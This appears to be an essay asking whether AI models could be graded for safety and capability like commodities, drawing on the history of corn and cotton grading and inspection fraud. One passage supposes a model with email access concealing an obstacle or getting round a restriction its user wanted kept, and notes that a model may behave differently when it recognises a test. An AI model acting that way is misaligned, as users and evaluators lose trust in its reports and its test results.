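# Could AI models be graded for safety and capability the way commodities are?

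## What a commodity grade does and what an AI grade would have to do

A commodity grade is a named quality class with published limits. A grader tests a sample and assigns the class, and buyer and seller accept that result instead of inspecting the goods themselves. Grain, cotton, metals and many other bulk goods have grades, which is why people can buy them unseen, from strangers, months before delivery. Buyers of artificial intelligence have few such grades to rely on, although a few bodies have begun to publish safety grades. They mostly choose a model by its test scores, by its maker's name, or by trying it out. Whether AI models could be graded for capability and safety the way corn is graded depends first on what makes a corn grade work.

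### U.S. No. 2 yellow corn

*United States Standards for Corn*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), sets the limits for five numbered grades. Corn that doesn't qualify for any of the five, smells musty or contains things like glass is called Sample grade.

| Grade | Minimum test weight (pounds per bushel) | Heat-damaged kernels, maximum | All damaged kernels, maximum | Broken corn and foreign material, maximum |
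| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. No. 1 | 56 | 0.1% | 3% | 2% |
| U.S. No. 2 | 54 | 0.2% | 5% | 3% |
| U.S. No. 3 | 52 | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |
| U.S. No. 4 | 49 | 1.0% | 10% | 5% |
| U.S. No. 5 | 46 | 3.0% | 15% | 7% |

Each column is a grade factor, a measured property used to determine the grade. Test weight is the weight of a fixed volume of corn, so it measures density. Damaged kernels include mouldy, sprouted, frost-damaged and insect-bored ones. Broken corn and foreign material is whatever falls through a metal sieve with round holes 12/64 of an inch across, plus anything other than corn that stays on top. The regulation even specifies the thickness of the metal, 0.032 inch. In yellow corn, no more than 5% may be another colour.

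A corn lot's worst factor determines its grade. The U.S. Grains Council's *Corn Export Cargo Quality Report 2014/2015* describes a lot that meets No. 2 on every factor but one and is therefore graded No. 3. Inspectors don't average the factors into one score, so being very clean can't make up for a lot having too many damaged kernels.

The table has no column for moisture, protein or aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces. The Federal Grain Inspection Service (2025), the office of the US Department of Agriculture that runs the system, requires a separate aflatoxin test on all exported corn unless the contract states otherwise. So even for corn, the test for a serious safety hazard is separate from the numbered grade.

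Suppose an overseas feed company buys a shipload of corn on the standard trade form, the North American Export Grain Association (NAEGA)'s *Free on Board (FOB) Export Contract U.S.A./Canada* (2024). Quality is final at the port of loading, according to the official inspection certificate. The buyer pays against documents that include this certificate, and nobody on its side needs to have seen the corn. Either party can call for an appeal inspection, but only before or during loading. The buyer also gives up the implied warranty of merchantability, the law's default promise that goods are fit for ordinary sale, for any defect that a reasonable examination at delivery would not have revealed. The buyer therefore bears most of the risk of defects that the examination misses, and would be foolish to agree to this without trusting the inspectors.

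The certificate also makes the corn fungible, meaning that a buyer can accept any unit of the same grade. Under the NAEGA form, if a chain of resales loops back to an earlier seller, the parties can settle their price differences in money instead of delivering the corn. A futures contract under CME Group's *Corn Futures* rules is for 5,000 bushels of No. 2 yellow corn and doesn't name a farm or a seller. The seller can also deliver No. 1 for 1½ cents a bushel more, or No. 3 for 2 to 4 cents less. Delivering No. 3 reduces the seller's payment by $100 to $200 per contract.

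Many people in the grain trade evidently think a grade is worth the fee even when the law doesn't require one. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Grain Standards Act* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, says that official inspection is compulsory for most exports but optional for grain sold domestically. Grain inspected by choice made up an average of 58% of all officially inspected grain between 2015 and 2024.

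### Rankings, certificates, brands and specifications

People use the word "grade" loosely for several other things, and AI already has most of them.

A ranking compares things with one another, so the top model on a leaderboard falls to second place when a better one comes out, even though the first model hasn't changed. A commodity grade has fixed limits, so corn that meets the limits for No. 2 is No. 2 whether the harvest is good or bad. A pass/fail certificate also has a fixed limit, but only one, and goods that fail may have no market. With several grades, buyers can price the difference between them, as the futures exchange does.

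A customer who buys by brand relies on the seller's record. An inspector grades a particular lot regardless of who grew it, so an unknown farmer's No. 2 corn can sell for the same price as a famous farmer's.

A contract specification contains whatever terms the two parties agree on, and a grade is usually one line of it. CME Group adds its own 15% cap on moisture to the government's grade. The U.S. Grains Council says export buyers add terms such as a minimum protein content. An AI buyer can already write as long and strict a specification as it likes, but it has to invent and test nearly every line itself because no public grade exists that its suppliers, its insurer and a court would all interpret the same way.

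### Six conditions for a reliable grade

Corn grades rest on six conditions, and an AI grade would need a counterpart to each.

1. A defined unit. Inspectors grade a lot, which the U.S. Code, the compiled federal statutes, defines as "a specific quantity of grain identified as such".
2. A measurable factor. Anyone with the prescribed sieve and a scale can find the percentage of broken corn and foreign material.
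3. A representative sample. At export elevators a mechanical device takes a portion of the moving grain every 500 bushels, just before the grain enters the ship.
4. Graders who agree. In fiscal year 2025 the Federal Grain Inspection Service sent out 317 prepared samples to test whether more than 90 quality specialists could identify the same damage.
5. A certificate tied to what is delivered. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may knowingly put an official grade on a container unless officials sampled the grain inside it, or sampled it on its way in.
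6. A penalty for a false grade. Knowingly issuing a false certificate is a felony under the U.S. Code, with up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $20,000, or both.

The third condition separates official samples from submitted ones, a distinction that is important for AI. Under the eCFR's *Sample requirements; general*, a sample counts as representative only if official staff took it in the prescribed size and manner, and they must then protect it from manipulation and substitution. An owner may bring in a handful of corn and ask for an inspection, but the law classes that as a "submitted sample". A developer that publishes its own test scores, or gives an outside evaluator a copy of the model prepared for the evaluation, is offering the equivalent of a submitted sample.

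Graders also find it harder to agree on damage than on what a sieve measures, because they judge damage by eye. The Federal Grain Inspection Service's *Quality Assurance* page says that every inspector works from the same approved reference slides, so that a borderline kernel is graded the same in Louisiana as in Ohio. Traders who disagree with a result can request a reinspection or an appeal. In fiscal year 2025, the Service carried out 73,288 original inspections, 2,397 reinspections (about 3% of the original number) and 755 appeals (about 1%). These figures are evidence that the trade mostly accepts the grades, but only weak evidence that the grades are right, because they count challenges rather than reversals. The Congressional Research Service explains that each district has a single official agency, with limited exceptions, to stop exporters from "grade shopping" for a lenient one.

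### What a seller of AI sells

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted by training the model on data. A provider, which may be the same firm, runs the model and sells access to it. Customers can pay for different things, and the first condition, a defined unit, applies differently to each.

Some developers release a model's weights as a file that customers can download and run on their own machines. A checksum (a short code computed from the file) can confirm that a customer's copy is identical to the original, which is a closer match than any two lots of corn. This is the easy case for a grader, at least until the customer modifies the file or runs it with different settings.

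An endpoint is the network address through which a provider sells answers from a model. The customer never sees the weights, and the provider can update the model, compress it to save money or replace it with another without changing the address. The nearest equivalent to a commodity lot is probably a named version of a model, with stated settings, from a named provider, over a stated period.

Just as a wheat grade doesn't guarantee good bread, a grade for a model's weights may not hold for a product built around the model, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool or a customer-service agent. The product's behavior also depends on its standing instructions, the data and software it can reach, and the filters that screen requests and answers.

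Models would not have to be identical to be graded. Corn varies with the seed, the soil and the weather, but it trades as one good because buyers have agreed which differences matter and ignore the rest. A class of AI models could be fungible on the same terms, for buyers whose needs the grade factors cover. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) considers a different case, in which competing firms match each other so closely that none can keep a lead in performance. Customers would then have no reason to pay more for one model than for a functionally identical rival. Kannegieter judged in March 2025 that this had not yet happened. The difficulty for grading is that general-purpose models have many uses. Corn has a few main uses, and the U.S. Code directs that grain standards reflect the characteristics that give grain its value in those uses. A general-purpose model may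 both draft contracts and write software, and the same factors are unlikely to predict its value in both.

### The properties to grade

The closest thing AI has to the sieve is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A corn sample is taken from the goods on sale, but a benchmark's questions are chosen by someone, so a buyer can use the score to judge how a model would do on their own work only to the extent that the questions resemble that work.

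Most benchmarks measure capability, meaning what a model can do, such as solving a physics problem or repairing a faulty program. One success is often enough to show that a model has a capability, but not that it is reliable, meaning that it does the same task correctly every time. If a model gets a task right on 90% of attempts, and its errors are independent, it has about a 35% chance of getting through ten attempts without a mistake. Grain inspectors face a similar problem, because a shipload with a good average can still contain a bad patch. According to the U.S. Grains Council, they therefore inspect each shipment in portions called sublots. A sublot that differs too much from the rest goes back to the elevator or gets its own certificate.

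Safety is the degree to which a model avoids causing or assisting harm. Testers can measure part of it by counting. They can send a model thousands of requests for dangerous or abusive material and report the violation rate, which is the share of requests that the model answers in a way the safety standard forbids. This rate is much like the percentage of damaged kernels in a grain sample.

Disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when several actions are open to it, looks much less like a commodity property than capability does. Suppose a firm gives a model access to its email and accounts, and the model reaches an obstacle halfway through a task. It might report the problem, conceal it, or find a way round a restriction that its user wanted kept. A capability test shows which of these the model could do, but the buyer needs to know which it will do, in situations that no tester thought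 of. Unlike grain, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

### Who would use a grade

Government and corporate procurement officers would want an AI grade they could use the way grain buyers use "No. 2 or better". They could specify the grade in one line of a tender, compare bids from firms they had never dealt with, and defend their choice afterwards. A few broad classes would probably be enough for them, provided the limits of each class were public and the grader was independent of the bidders.

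An insurer would have to know that models in a better class lead to fewer or smaller claims, and that a model would stay in its class for the length of the policy. An unannounced update could change the model's class. The insurer would also care how many of its customers depend on the same model because, unlike a bad lot of corn, which harms only its buyers, a fault in a popular model can affect thousands of policyholders in the same week.

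Firms that build products on models would want to be able to switch between endpoints with the same grade when prices rise or a service fails, without retesting everything they have built. Reliability would therefore matter most to them, along with the fifth condition, that the certificate matches what the provider actually serves on a given day.

### The available evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such grades are possible. The history of grain, cotton and metals can show which arrangements kept grading honest and how traders got around those that did not. Economic theory and experiments on auditors can show when a grader has a reason to distort the result. Repeated measurements of the same model can show whether its score is stable enough to set grade limits, or whether the difference between two grades is mostly noise. Field audits, in which outsiders buy answers from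 providers and test them, can show whether customers receive the model they pay for. Observed gaming of AI tests can show how well a measure holds up once money or reputation depends on it. Existing grading schemes and attempts to trade AI on exchanges can show which properties anyone has been willing to grade or price. Legal cases can show what penalties the issuers of false grades face and whether buyers recover anything.

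## The historical record: grain

### From sacks to common bins

Early American wheat farmers didn't need grades. According to *The Service of Federal Grain Standards*, a 1938 US Department of Agriculture booklet, farmers in the Hudson valley bartered their wheat or sent it downriver to mills in the coast towns, and buyers inspected the grain themselves. Once farming had spread beyond the Mississippi, the buyer might be a thousand miles away, so dealers started sending a sample or signing a statement about the grain's quality. These statements didn't work very well, and merchants' associations began to employ inspectors.

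Storage was also changing, from sacks to elevators, which are large warehouses that hoist loose grain into tall bins and let it run out by gravity into a ship or railcar. A sack carried its owner's name, and a buyer could open it and inspect the grain. Pirrong (1995), in *The Efficient Scope of Private Transactions-Cost-Reducing Institutions*, a study of commodity exchanges, explains that bulk handling was much faster than handling sacks and lost less grain to spillage and weather. The elevators stored many owners' grain in the same bins, so owners couldn't get their original grain back. Each owner got a receipt instead, and whoever presented it could collect the same quantity of the same grade. Traders could then buy and sell receipts without moving any grain.

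A receipt for "No. 2 wheat" is of limited use unless people agree on what No. 2 wheat is. In the early 1850s each Chicago elevator sorted grain by its own system, and did so inconsistently. Wheat from one elevator was a poor substitute for wheat from another, farmers had little reason to keep their grain clean, and Chicago wheat got a bad reputation in the East. In 1857 the Chicago Board of Trade, a merchants' association, set city-wide grades for wheat, corn, oats, rye and barley and appointed inspectors to apply them. It also began measuring bushels by weight instead of volume. A new charter from the Illinois legislature then made the inspectors' decisions binding on all members. Pirrong points out that true futures trading began only after 1862. The members had wanted grades for ordinary sales of grain.

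*‘Deep’ Integration of 19th Century Grain Markets* (Velkar, 2010) argues that merchants, exchanges and committees made wheat easy to describe by negotiating over how to measure it and which differences to ignore. They did this while the number of varieties on sale in British markets rose from 16 in about 1850 to 65 in about 1880. The paper argues that the economist Alfred Marshall reversed cause and effect when he said people could trade wheat over long distances because they could describe it easily and exactly.

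British contracts of the period fit Velkar's argument. According to Pirrong, the London and Liverpool corn exchanges each had at least 64 standard contracts for grain of different origins. Importers bought Illinois grain by number, with the American inspection certificate final. They bought Russian grain by sample, and Argentine grain as "fair average quality", which they judged against samples that the exchange took from arriving shipments. The terms more likely differed because only some exporting countries had inspectors whom British buyers trusted than because the crops differed physically.

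If Velkar is right, the variety among AI models is not in itself a reason to think they can't be graded. But a negotiated limit is useful only if inspectors can measure what it applies to. A committee can set a 5% limit on damage in No. 2 corn because inspectors can already recognise a damaged kernel and weigh it. For some of the properties that AI buyers care about, such as how a model will behave in situations no one has tested, a committee would have nothing comparable to set a limit on.

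### Mixing

Common bins also gave elevator operators a new way to make money. No. 2 corn can presently have up to 5% damaged kernels, a limit unchanged since at least 1976. An elevator might hold 1,000 bushels with 2% damage and buy another 1,000 with 8%, which would only grade as No. 4 on their own. If the two lots have the same density and are otherwise sound, the mixture contains (20 + 80) / 2,000 = 5% damaged kernels, and all 2,000 bushels pass as No. 2. If No. 4 corn costs 10 cents a bushel less, the operator gains $100, minus the cost of mixing, without removing any damaged kernels.

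If the limit is L, a seller can mix each bushel of good grain with damage c with up to (L − c) / (d − L) bushels of bad grain with damage d, and the blend will still meet the limit. Grain that only just fails is therefore the easiest to hide by blending. The same 1,000 bushels at 2% can be mixed with up to 3,000 bushels at 6%.

This is why buyers tended to receive the bottom of every grade. An operator who shipped corn with 2% damage as No. 2 earned no more than if the corn had been at the grade's limit. Pirrong says that owners who stored good grain in Chicago almost always got worse grain back, because the operator had used theirs to improve cheaper grain. Farmers had less reason to grow or ship anything better than a grade's minimum. Some owners paid to mix their own grain down to the limit before delivering it, so that the elevator would have less extra quality to take.

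Mixing doesn't necessarily defraud the final buyer, who received the No. 2 grain they ordered and may have offered a price that assumed 5% damage. Producers of good grain lose more, as do buyers who need grain that is more uniform or better than the minimum. An AI provider could similarly mix by sending some requests to a weaker model while keeping its average score within the grade.

Modern export figures are compatible with the practice. The U.S. Grains Council's *Grade Factors* puts the average for broken corn and foreign material at 2.9% in three successive seasons, against a No. 2 limit of 3.0%. But corn also breaks whenever someone moves it, so an average this close to the limit doesn't prove that anyone aimed for it.

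### Why the Board of Trade could not enforce its own grades

Chicago's grain trade had worse abuses than mixing during and after the Civil War. Elevator operators and other sellers pressed inspectors to certify outgoing No. 2 wheat as No. 1, while incoming grain tended to be graded too low. Some elevators had equipment for siphoning grain back out of ships and railcars they had just loaded. In at least one case, operators sold receipts for grain they did not own, announced that the grain in store was "heating" (spoiling from mould and bacteria), and bought the receipts back after the price fell. Eastern buyers stopped relying on the grades and paid a discounted price for virtually all Chicago wheat.

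Honest grading would have benefited most of the Board's more than 1,000 members, but it would have cost the elevator operators money. Five partnerships controlled all 17 of the city's elevators, and no reform could work without them because they held the grain. For several years the Board proposed new systems for inspecting and weighing grain and registering receipts, and the operators sometimes agreed for a while. But in 1870 they refused to take steps against receipt fraud or to publish detailed figures for the grain they held.

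Pirrong gives three reasons why the members didn't pay the operators to accept honest grading. Every member would have benefited from honest grades whether or not he contributed, so each had a reason to leave the payment to the others. Each member also knew only what reform was worth to himself, which made it hard to divide the payment among a thousand people. And the operators could have taken the money and carried on as before.

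The Board could not punish the elevator operators either. When an ordinary trader broke a contract, the other members could refuse to deal with him without losing much business, since they had hundreds of others to trade with. But a boycott of the elevators would have shut down the members' own businesses. Anyone who quietly broke the boycott would have made a great deal of money, and the operators would gladly have kept his name secret.

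Pirrong checks this explanation against cases where private rules worked. In the 1870s the New York Produce Exchange and the railroads set up a system that graded each railcar of grain and let the railroad deliver any equivalent car. Both sides saved on handling, and the railroads had little chance to mix grain because moving it between cars was difficult. The system ran smoothly for decades. The Chicago Board successfully inspected flour, pork, fish and lumber. In 1906 it also imposed a rule against the elevators' interests, requiring members who bought grain after hours to pay a price set at a public auction. By then elevator operators needed the Board's futures market to protect themselves against price changes, so expulsion would have hurt them more than obeying.

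The comparisons make Pirrong's account fairly convincing, although there is only one big failure of private grading to explain, and Chicago and New York differed in other ways. If the account is right, broad support among buyers will not be enough for an AI grade to succeed. A provider that profits because customers can't tell what it is serving has the same reason to refuse inspection as the elevators had, and its customers may also be unable to do without it.

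### State inspection and the many kinds of No. 3 oats

The Board turned to the state. Illinois passed a series of warehouse and railroad laws from 1865 on, put an article on warehouses in its 1870 constitution, and took over grain inspection in 1871. The operators fought this up to the Supreme Court, which in *Munn v. Illinois* upheld the state's power to regulate them. Pirrong reports that every major market accepted Chicago's inspection as final by 1875. The rules on mixing seem to have had little measurable effect, though scholars disagree about this. So Illinois made its certificates credible but did little about the quality of grain buyers got within each grade.

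Other states and markets set up their own inspection, and by 1916 nine states had inspection departments. USDA describes the result as growing chaos. No. 2 corn had to be "dry" in one market and "reasonably dry" in another. No. 3 oats had more than 30 specifications, with minimum weights from 22 to 29 pounds a bushel. Inspectors often gave export wheat a grade far above its real quality. New wheat from the country often got a lower grade in early autumn, when many farmers had to sell, than the same kind of wheat got later. Complaints from British and French importers became serious in about 1898, and by 1906 foreign buyers were refusing certificates from certain American markets.

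USDA was promoting its own system when it wrote this, so it had no reason to understate the chaos, but the Congressional Research Service gives a similar account. The trouble could also have arisen without much dishonesty. Even if each market faithfully applied its own definition of No. 3 oats, a distant buyer would still learn very little from the name. AI graders would create the same problem if they based the same labels on different tests.

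After the grain trade failed to agree on voluntary standards, Congress passed the US Grain Standards Act in 1916. The Act gave the Secretary of Agriculture the power to set uniform standards, starting with corn, and required official inspection of much of the grain that traders sold by grade across state lines or abroad. State agencies, grain exchanges and private inspectors continued to do the ordinary inspecting under federal licences, while federal supervisors checked samples of their work and heard appeals. In the 1930s traders appealed about 4% of inspections. Licensed inspectors could not own or work for a grain business.

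### The scandal of the 1970s

The 1916 arrangement lasted 60 years and ended in mass convictions. *Assessment Of The National Grain Inspection System* is a good guide to what went wrong. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published it in February 1976. By then there were 111 inspection agencies, of which 23 belonged to states, 41 to trade groups and 47 to private owners.

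Many grain companies had a stake in an inspection agency, which the law allowed even though it barred inspectors from having a stake in a grain company. At one private agency, officials of grain companies held four of the seven seats on the board, which appointed the chief inspector and set the fees. The agency inspected grain for three of those companies. Federal investigators found three other agencies that had started with loans of $10,000 to $30,000 from companies whose grain they would inspect. One grain company disclosed that inspection staff had received cash, liquor, meals and tickets to sporting events. Over ten years, it had also paid $47,523 to buy back 17,743 bushels of its own grain that inspectors had taken as samples, and the staff had divided the money among themselves.

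A United States Attorney told Congress that many private inspectors, whose wages came from the elevator's fees, "seem to feel that their loyalty is to the elevator". Researchers have since studied this conflict of interest in experiments on auditors paid by the firms they audit.

The sellers cheated on weight as well as quality. *The National Grain Inspection System* (Staats, 1976), Senate testimony by the head of GAO, describes their methods. Some elevators altered the scales just before loading. Others weighed grain, recorded it as loaded and then ran it back into the storage bins, or changed the figures on the printed weight tape by hand. One company short-weighed outbound ships as a matter of policy. Between August 1974 and December 1975, 21 people pleaded guilty to improper weighing or were convicted of it.

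The bribes Staats describes were for a different certificate, which stated that a ship's hold was clean and dry enough for grain. Six licensed staff at ports on the Gulf of Mexico pleaded guilty to or were convicted of falsifying these certificates. The bribes were as high as $3,500 each. The wider investigations also found deliberate misgrading. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal grand juries issued 124 indictments against 94 people and 14 firms between 1974 and 1976. By 1977, courts had convicted all the firms and all but one of the people.

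Many wrong grades probably had more ordinary causes. When federal supervisors regraded samples in fiscal year 1975, they found the original grade wrong between 10% and 20% of the time on average, and more than 30% at some locations. One inspector had done 116 inspections in a day and skipped some of the required steps. The Department of Agriculture had 223 field employees to supervise about 2,655 inspectors, samplers and technicians, and they spent only about 40% of their time on supervision. Some inspectors had worked at the same elevator for 15 years.

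GAO staff visited nine foreign countries, where many buyers believed they regularly got less grain, and of lower quality, than they had paid for. Many had shifted some of their purchases from the United States to other countries, and a few had stopped buying American grain altogether. GAO did not think anyone could calculate the lost sales, but inspected grain exports were worth $12.5 billion in fiscal year 1975. Most of these buyers still expected the United States to be their main supplier, so the trade continued despite serious damage to the grade's reputation.

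GAO wanted the federal government to take over inspection at the ports and then at the main inland terminals. The Department preferred to keep the existing structure and add supervision and heavier penalties. GAO replied that no practical amount of supervision could stop people determined to evade the system.

The Grain Standards Act of 1976 removed private agencies from the ports but let them continue inspecting grain inland. It created the Federal Grain Inspection Service and assigned export inspection to the Service's staff or to state agencies under its supervision. It also made official weighing part of the system. Private agencies inland had to meet new rules on conflicts of interest, and their authority to inspect expired after three years at most unless the Service renewed it. The Act also introduced the rule of one agency per area, which was meant to stop grade shopping, although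 elevators still paid for their own inspections.

### What GAO found afterwards

Three years later GAO went back to the foreign buyers, interviewing 63 traders and users of grain in seven countries for *Federal Export Grain Inspection And Weighing Programs* (1979). Many saw some improvement. They partly credited the new federal weighing programme for better weights, but attributed the better quality mostly to good harvests.

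The remaining complaints were often about the rules rather than dishonest inspectors. GAO examined the logs of 271 ship loadings and found that about 40% included grain below the certified grade, which made up as much as 24% of a shipment. The Service's procedures allowed this within limits. A buyer who took the whole cargo might not mind, but several buyers often shared a ship, and one of them could receive the substandard grain. GAO recommended a ban on loading below-grade grain into shared cargoes, and the Service disagreed. The official rules also allowed rounding that could understate the waste material in sorghum by up to 0.99% of the shipment, and the buyer paid for that waste as grain.

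GAO's *Grain Inspection And Weighing Systems In The Interior Of The United States* (1980) describes "grade shaving" inland, where private agencies still worked. An inspector adjusts a result that falls close to a grade limit, or to a point where the price drops, generally in favour of the elevator paying for the inspection. An elevator manager might appeal a result of 2.1%, which keeps corn from being graded No. 1, but has no reason to appeal one of 2.0%.

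GAO's staff looked for this in about 2,500 certificates for barges leaving elevators in fiscal year 1978. If inspectors were recording what they measured, a fair number of results should have been just over the line. Only six corn certificates showed 2.1% broken corn and foreign material, and only three soybean certificates showed foreign material one-tenth of a point above a known grade or discount line. GAO called the results "startling". Careful mixing alone doesn't explain the gap well, because it would put many barges close to the limit and sampling error should have pushed some of them over. Certificates for grain arriving at elevators by truck and rail had a more normal spread. In December 1979 the Service itself concluded that shaving had occurred in some cases, and it threatened administrative or criminal action over any new ones.

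The certificates alone were enough to show this without regrading any corn, because honest graders don't avoid recording one particular number. The same check would be possible for an AI grade if the grader published the underlying results as well as the final grade.

GAO also compared about 50,000 original measurements with federal ones taken from the same sample or lot. About 4% differed by more than the Service's tolerance, when chance should have produced no more than 0.3%. At individual inspection points, the rate ranged from zero to 26%. These percentages are less reliable than they appear, because GAO also found that the samples the Service regraded were not representative of inspectors' work. They also don't show that accuracy had improved since 1975, because the earlier 10% to 20% counted wrong grades and the later 4% counted individual measurements. Some errors were honest mistakes.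 One inspector passed five sour and musty samples because his allergy medicine had impaired his sense of smell.

GAO nevertheless advised Congress to leave the inland system's structure alone. Most of the grain traders it interviewed were satisfied. A company that distrusted the grades in one market could also take its business to another, which had been much harder for foreign buyers in 1975.

### The system today

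Private agencies still inspect a good deal of American grain. The Congressional Research Service counts 31 of them, along with ten state agencies, all under federal supervision. Federal staff inspected 66.1 million of the 125.7 million metric tons exported with official certificates in fiscal year 2024. Agencies away from the ports, most of them private, inspected 24.3 million tons. That was about twice as much as in 2015, partly because more grain now leaves by rail and in containers. The rule of one agency per area still applies, but in April 2025 there were 47 exceptions, all for customers who had not been using their assigned agency.

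From 2015 to 2024, the amount of grain officially inspected in the United States each year averaged 58% of the eligible grain grown there. (Coincidentally, 58% is also the share of inspected grain that owners chose to have inspected.) The first figure is only a rough guide to how much of the crop gets a grade, because harvest years and fiscal years don't match and inspectors may see the same grain more than once. In 1976, Staats said that export grain often went through four or five inspections.

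Demand for official grades can also fall when trade is going well. GAO's *Grain Inspection* (1993) reports that official domestic inspections dropped about 19% between 1985 and 1992. Grain companies had merged, more of them graded in-house, and buyers had more confidence in what sellers shipped. Large AI buyers with their own testing teams might also see little need to pay for a public grade. The grade would then matter most to smaller customers and to buyers who don't know the seller.

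It's hard to know how far this history applies outside the United States, let alone outside grain. Congress changed the law, courts convicted dozens of people and the weather improved, all within a few years, so nobody can say how much the 1976 Act did by itself. Other countries also managed without American-style grades. In 1938, USDA described the final certificate as peculiar to the United States and Canada, and much of the world's grain trade relied on samples and arbitration after arrival. The American record is stronger evidence that licensed inspection can fail when grain companies influence the inspectors than that only its replacement can work.

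The present system also has weaknesses. Fees pay for the inspections, so the Service's income falls when exports do, and in fiscal year 2023 its reserve for direct inspections was half a million dollars below zero. Inspectors still do much of the grading by sight and smell. The *United States Grain Standards Reauthorization Act of 2025*, a bill the House of Representatives passed that year, would require the Secretary of Agriculture to prioritize better grading technology.

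## The historical record: cotton

### Grading by eye

For most of cotton's history, no instrument could grade it, whereas grain inspectors could weigh what fell through a sieve. A grader, called a classer, pulled apart a handful of cotton from the bale, looked at its colour and the bits of leaf in it, and drew out a tuft to judge the fibres' length. He then gave the cotton a grade such as "middling" or "ordinary". *The Classification of Cotton* (Delhom, Knowlton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Liverpool merchants were using these terms by 1825. In 1874 representatives of American exchanges adopted five grades, from Good Middling down to Ordinary.

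The exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Liverpool used the same grade names, but each classed cotton by its own reference samples. Colour and leaf change gradually from one grade to the next, so a bale could be middling in one port and low middling in another. New Orleans mostly shipped cotton and Liverpool mostly received it, so their members had opposite interests when a bale's grade was in doubt. Cotton Incorporated's *The Classification of Cotton* (2018), an industry handbook based on the USDA's own, describes a 1907 meeting in Atlanta where delegates from the international cotton trade called for uniform standards to remove price differences between markets and provide a way to settle disputes.

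USDA issued the first official American standards in 1909, with nine grades. A standard was a box of real cotton that a classer could hold next to a sample.

### New York's fixed price differences

The seller of a futures contract on the New York Cotton Exchange could deliver any of about 30 grades, and the exchange fixed in advance how much more or less than middling each grade was worth. Lipartito (1983), in *The New York Cotton Exchange and the Development of the Cotton Futures Market*, explains that the exchange revised these differences less and less often to stop members from manipulating them. The official differences then fell out of line with the market, a problem that better classing alone couldn't solve.

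Suppose middling cotton costs 10 cents a pound. The exchange values a poor grade at 1 cent less, but mills will pay only 8 cents for it. A seller can buy the poor cotton for 8 cents, deliver it and receive 9 cents, a gain of $5 on a 500-pound bale. Every seller has a reason to deliver whichever grade the exchange overvalues most. Buyers expect this and offer less for the contract.

Herbert Knox Smith, the federal Commissioner of Corporations, investigated the New York Cotton Exchange and reported to President Roosevelt in 1908. The Jeffersonian's *New York Cotton Exchange a "Gambling Institution"* (1908) printed long extracts from his findings, including passages in the exchange's favour, although the paper was a Georgia weekly hostile to the exchange. Smith rejected the popular belief that New York's warehouses were full of old, worthless cotton, since the whole stock had fallen to about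 5,000 bales in October 1900. Some bales, however, had sat there for four years because nobody wanted them at the official price difference. Spinners couldn't buy their cotton on the exchange because they were almost certain to get several different kinds on one contract.

Smith also found that the exchange had certified cotton below the lowest deliverable grade. The exchange's board of appeals had deliberately allowed it, against the judgement of members of the classification committee. The exchange's defenders said that only a few hundred bales were involved, so a buyer needn't worry about receiving one, an argument Smith thought was absurd.

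Lipartito believes the fixed differences were deliberate policy. New York's trade in actual cotton was shrinking, and overvaluing poor cotton drew bales to the city. Southern exchanges didn't have that problem and supported federal regulation, partly because they were jealous of New York. Lipartito thinks the New York exchange tried to reform but lacked the power to solve the problem privately, much as the Chicago Board of Trade had lacked the power to solve its problem with elevators. An earlier historian, Robert Bouilly, thought the New York exchange was unwilling to reform.

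The Cotton Futures Act of 1914 put a prohibitive tax on contracts that didn't meet its terms. According to the abstract of *The United States Cotton Futures Act* (*American Economic Review*, 1915), New York changed its contract the following February "after years of defiance". A federal court then held the Act unconstitutional because the tax bill had started in the Senate instead of the House, and Congress re-enacted it in 1916.

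Under the Act, USDA defined the grades but the market set the price differences between them. *Cotton Futures*, a compilation of the law as later amended, says the parties had to use the actual difference in value on the sixth business day before the settlement date. The Secretary of Agriculture could take prices only from markets with enough sales to reflect real values. The codified law, in OpenJurist's *7 USC 15b*, also forbids delivering cotton graded below low middling.

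Fixed price differences between grades can work when the range of grades is narrow. CME Group's corn contract, which accepts only three grades, still uses them. A contract for AI models that set a permanent discount for a lower class would be riskier because model prices change quickly.

### Keeping the boxes the same

The Cotton Standards Act of 1923 extended the official standards to ordinary sales of cotton across state lines and abroad. European cotton associations agreed to use them the same year, and the American standards for upland cotton, the main US type, became the "universal" standards. A 1924 agreement gave the associations a part in examining and approving copies of the boxes. USDA's *A Chronological Summary of Major Events in the Development of U.S. Cotton Standards* lists the conferences that followed, the first in 1925, then every two years, and later every three.

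USDA's *30th Universal Cotton Standards Conference* (2024), the programme for the most recent conference, shows how the copying works. Delegates compared a reserve set and a new guide set with originals from 1986. They then had to choose fresh cotton to replace the originals and the reserve, and draw "key sets" for USDA and the laboratories that settle disputes. Finally, they checked the "practical forms", the boxes used in everyday work. Trade representatives approved 1,500 of these in 2023, according to *Universal Cotton Standards Matching Meeting* (2023).

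This checking can be very detailed. At the 2022 review of the guide boxes, the reviewers had some fine leaf added to two of the low grades, according to the Bremen Cotton Exchange, whose vice-president attended. Each box holds six samples, which mark the bottom of the grade's colour range. The practical forms expire after a year, because cotton changes colour as it ages and handling wears it out.

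USDA also changes the standards on purpose when the crop changes. By 1962 American cotton had less trash and fewer spots than the samples in the boxes, so the conference agreed to new standards, which took effect the following June. Middling cotton was therefore not quite the same in 1964 as in 1960, but everyone had a year to prepare. An AI grade would need a similar procedure for replacing test questions that have leaked or become too easy, and people would have to check the new questions against the old ones.

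No part of the trade can change the boxes by itself. American producers and ginners (who separate the fibre from the seed) have 12 of the advisory committee's 36 votes. American merchants, American textile manufacturers, foreign merchants and foreign spinners have six each. A recommendation needs three-quarters of the votes, so if everyone votes, any ten can block it. In 1965 the producers and ginners wanted new standards for a low grade of spotted cotton, but every other group opposed them.

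### From the eye to the machine

USDA moved classing to machines one factor at a time. According to Delhom and colleagues, machines took over fibre length in 1991, colour in 2000 and leaf in 2011. Human classers still look for extraneous matter, which is anything other than fibre and leaf, such as bark, oil or plastic. This is the most open-ended factor, and one of its codes is "other".

Nearly all American cotton now goes through these steps:

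1. A licensed agent, usually the operator of the gin or warehouse, takes at least 4 ounces from each side of a 500-pound bale. A tag with the bale's unique number goes with the sample.
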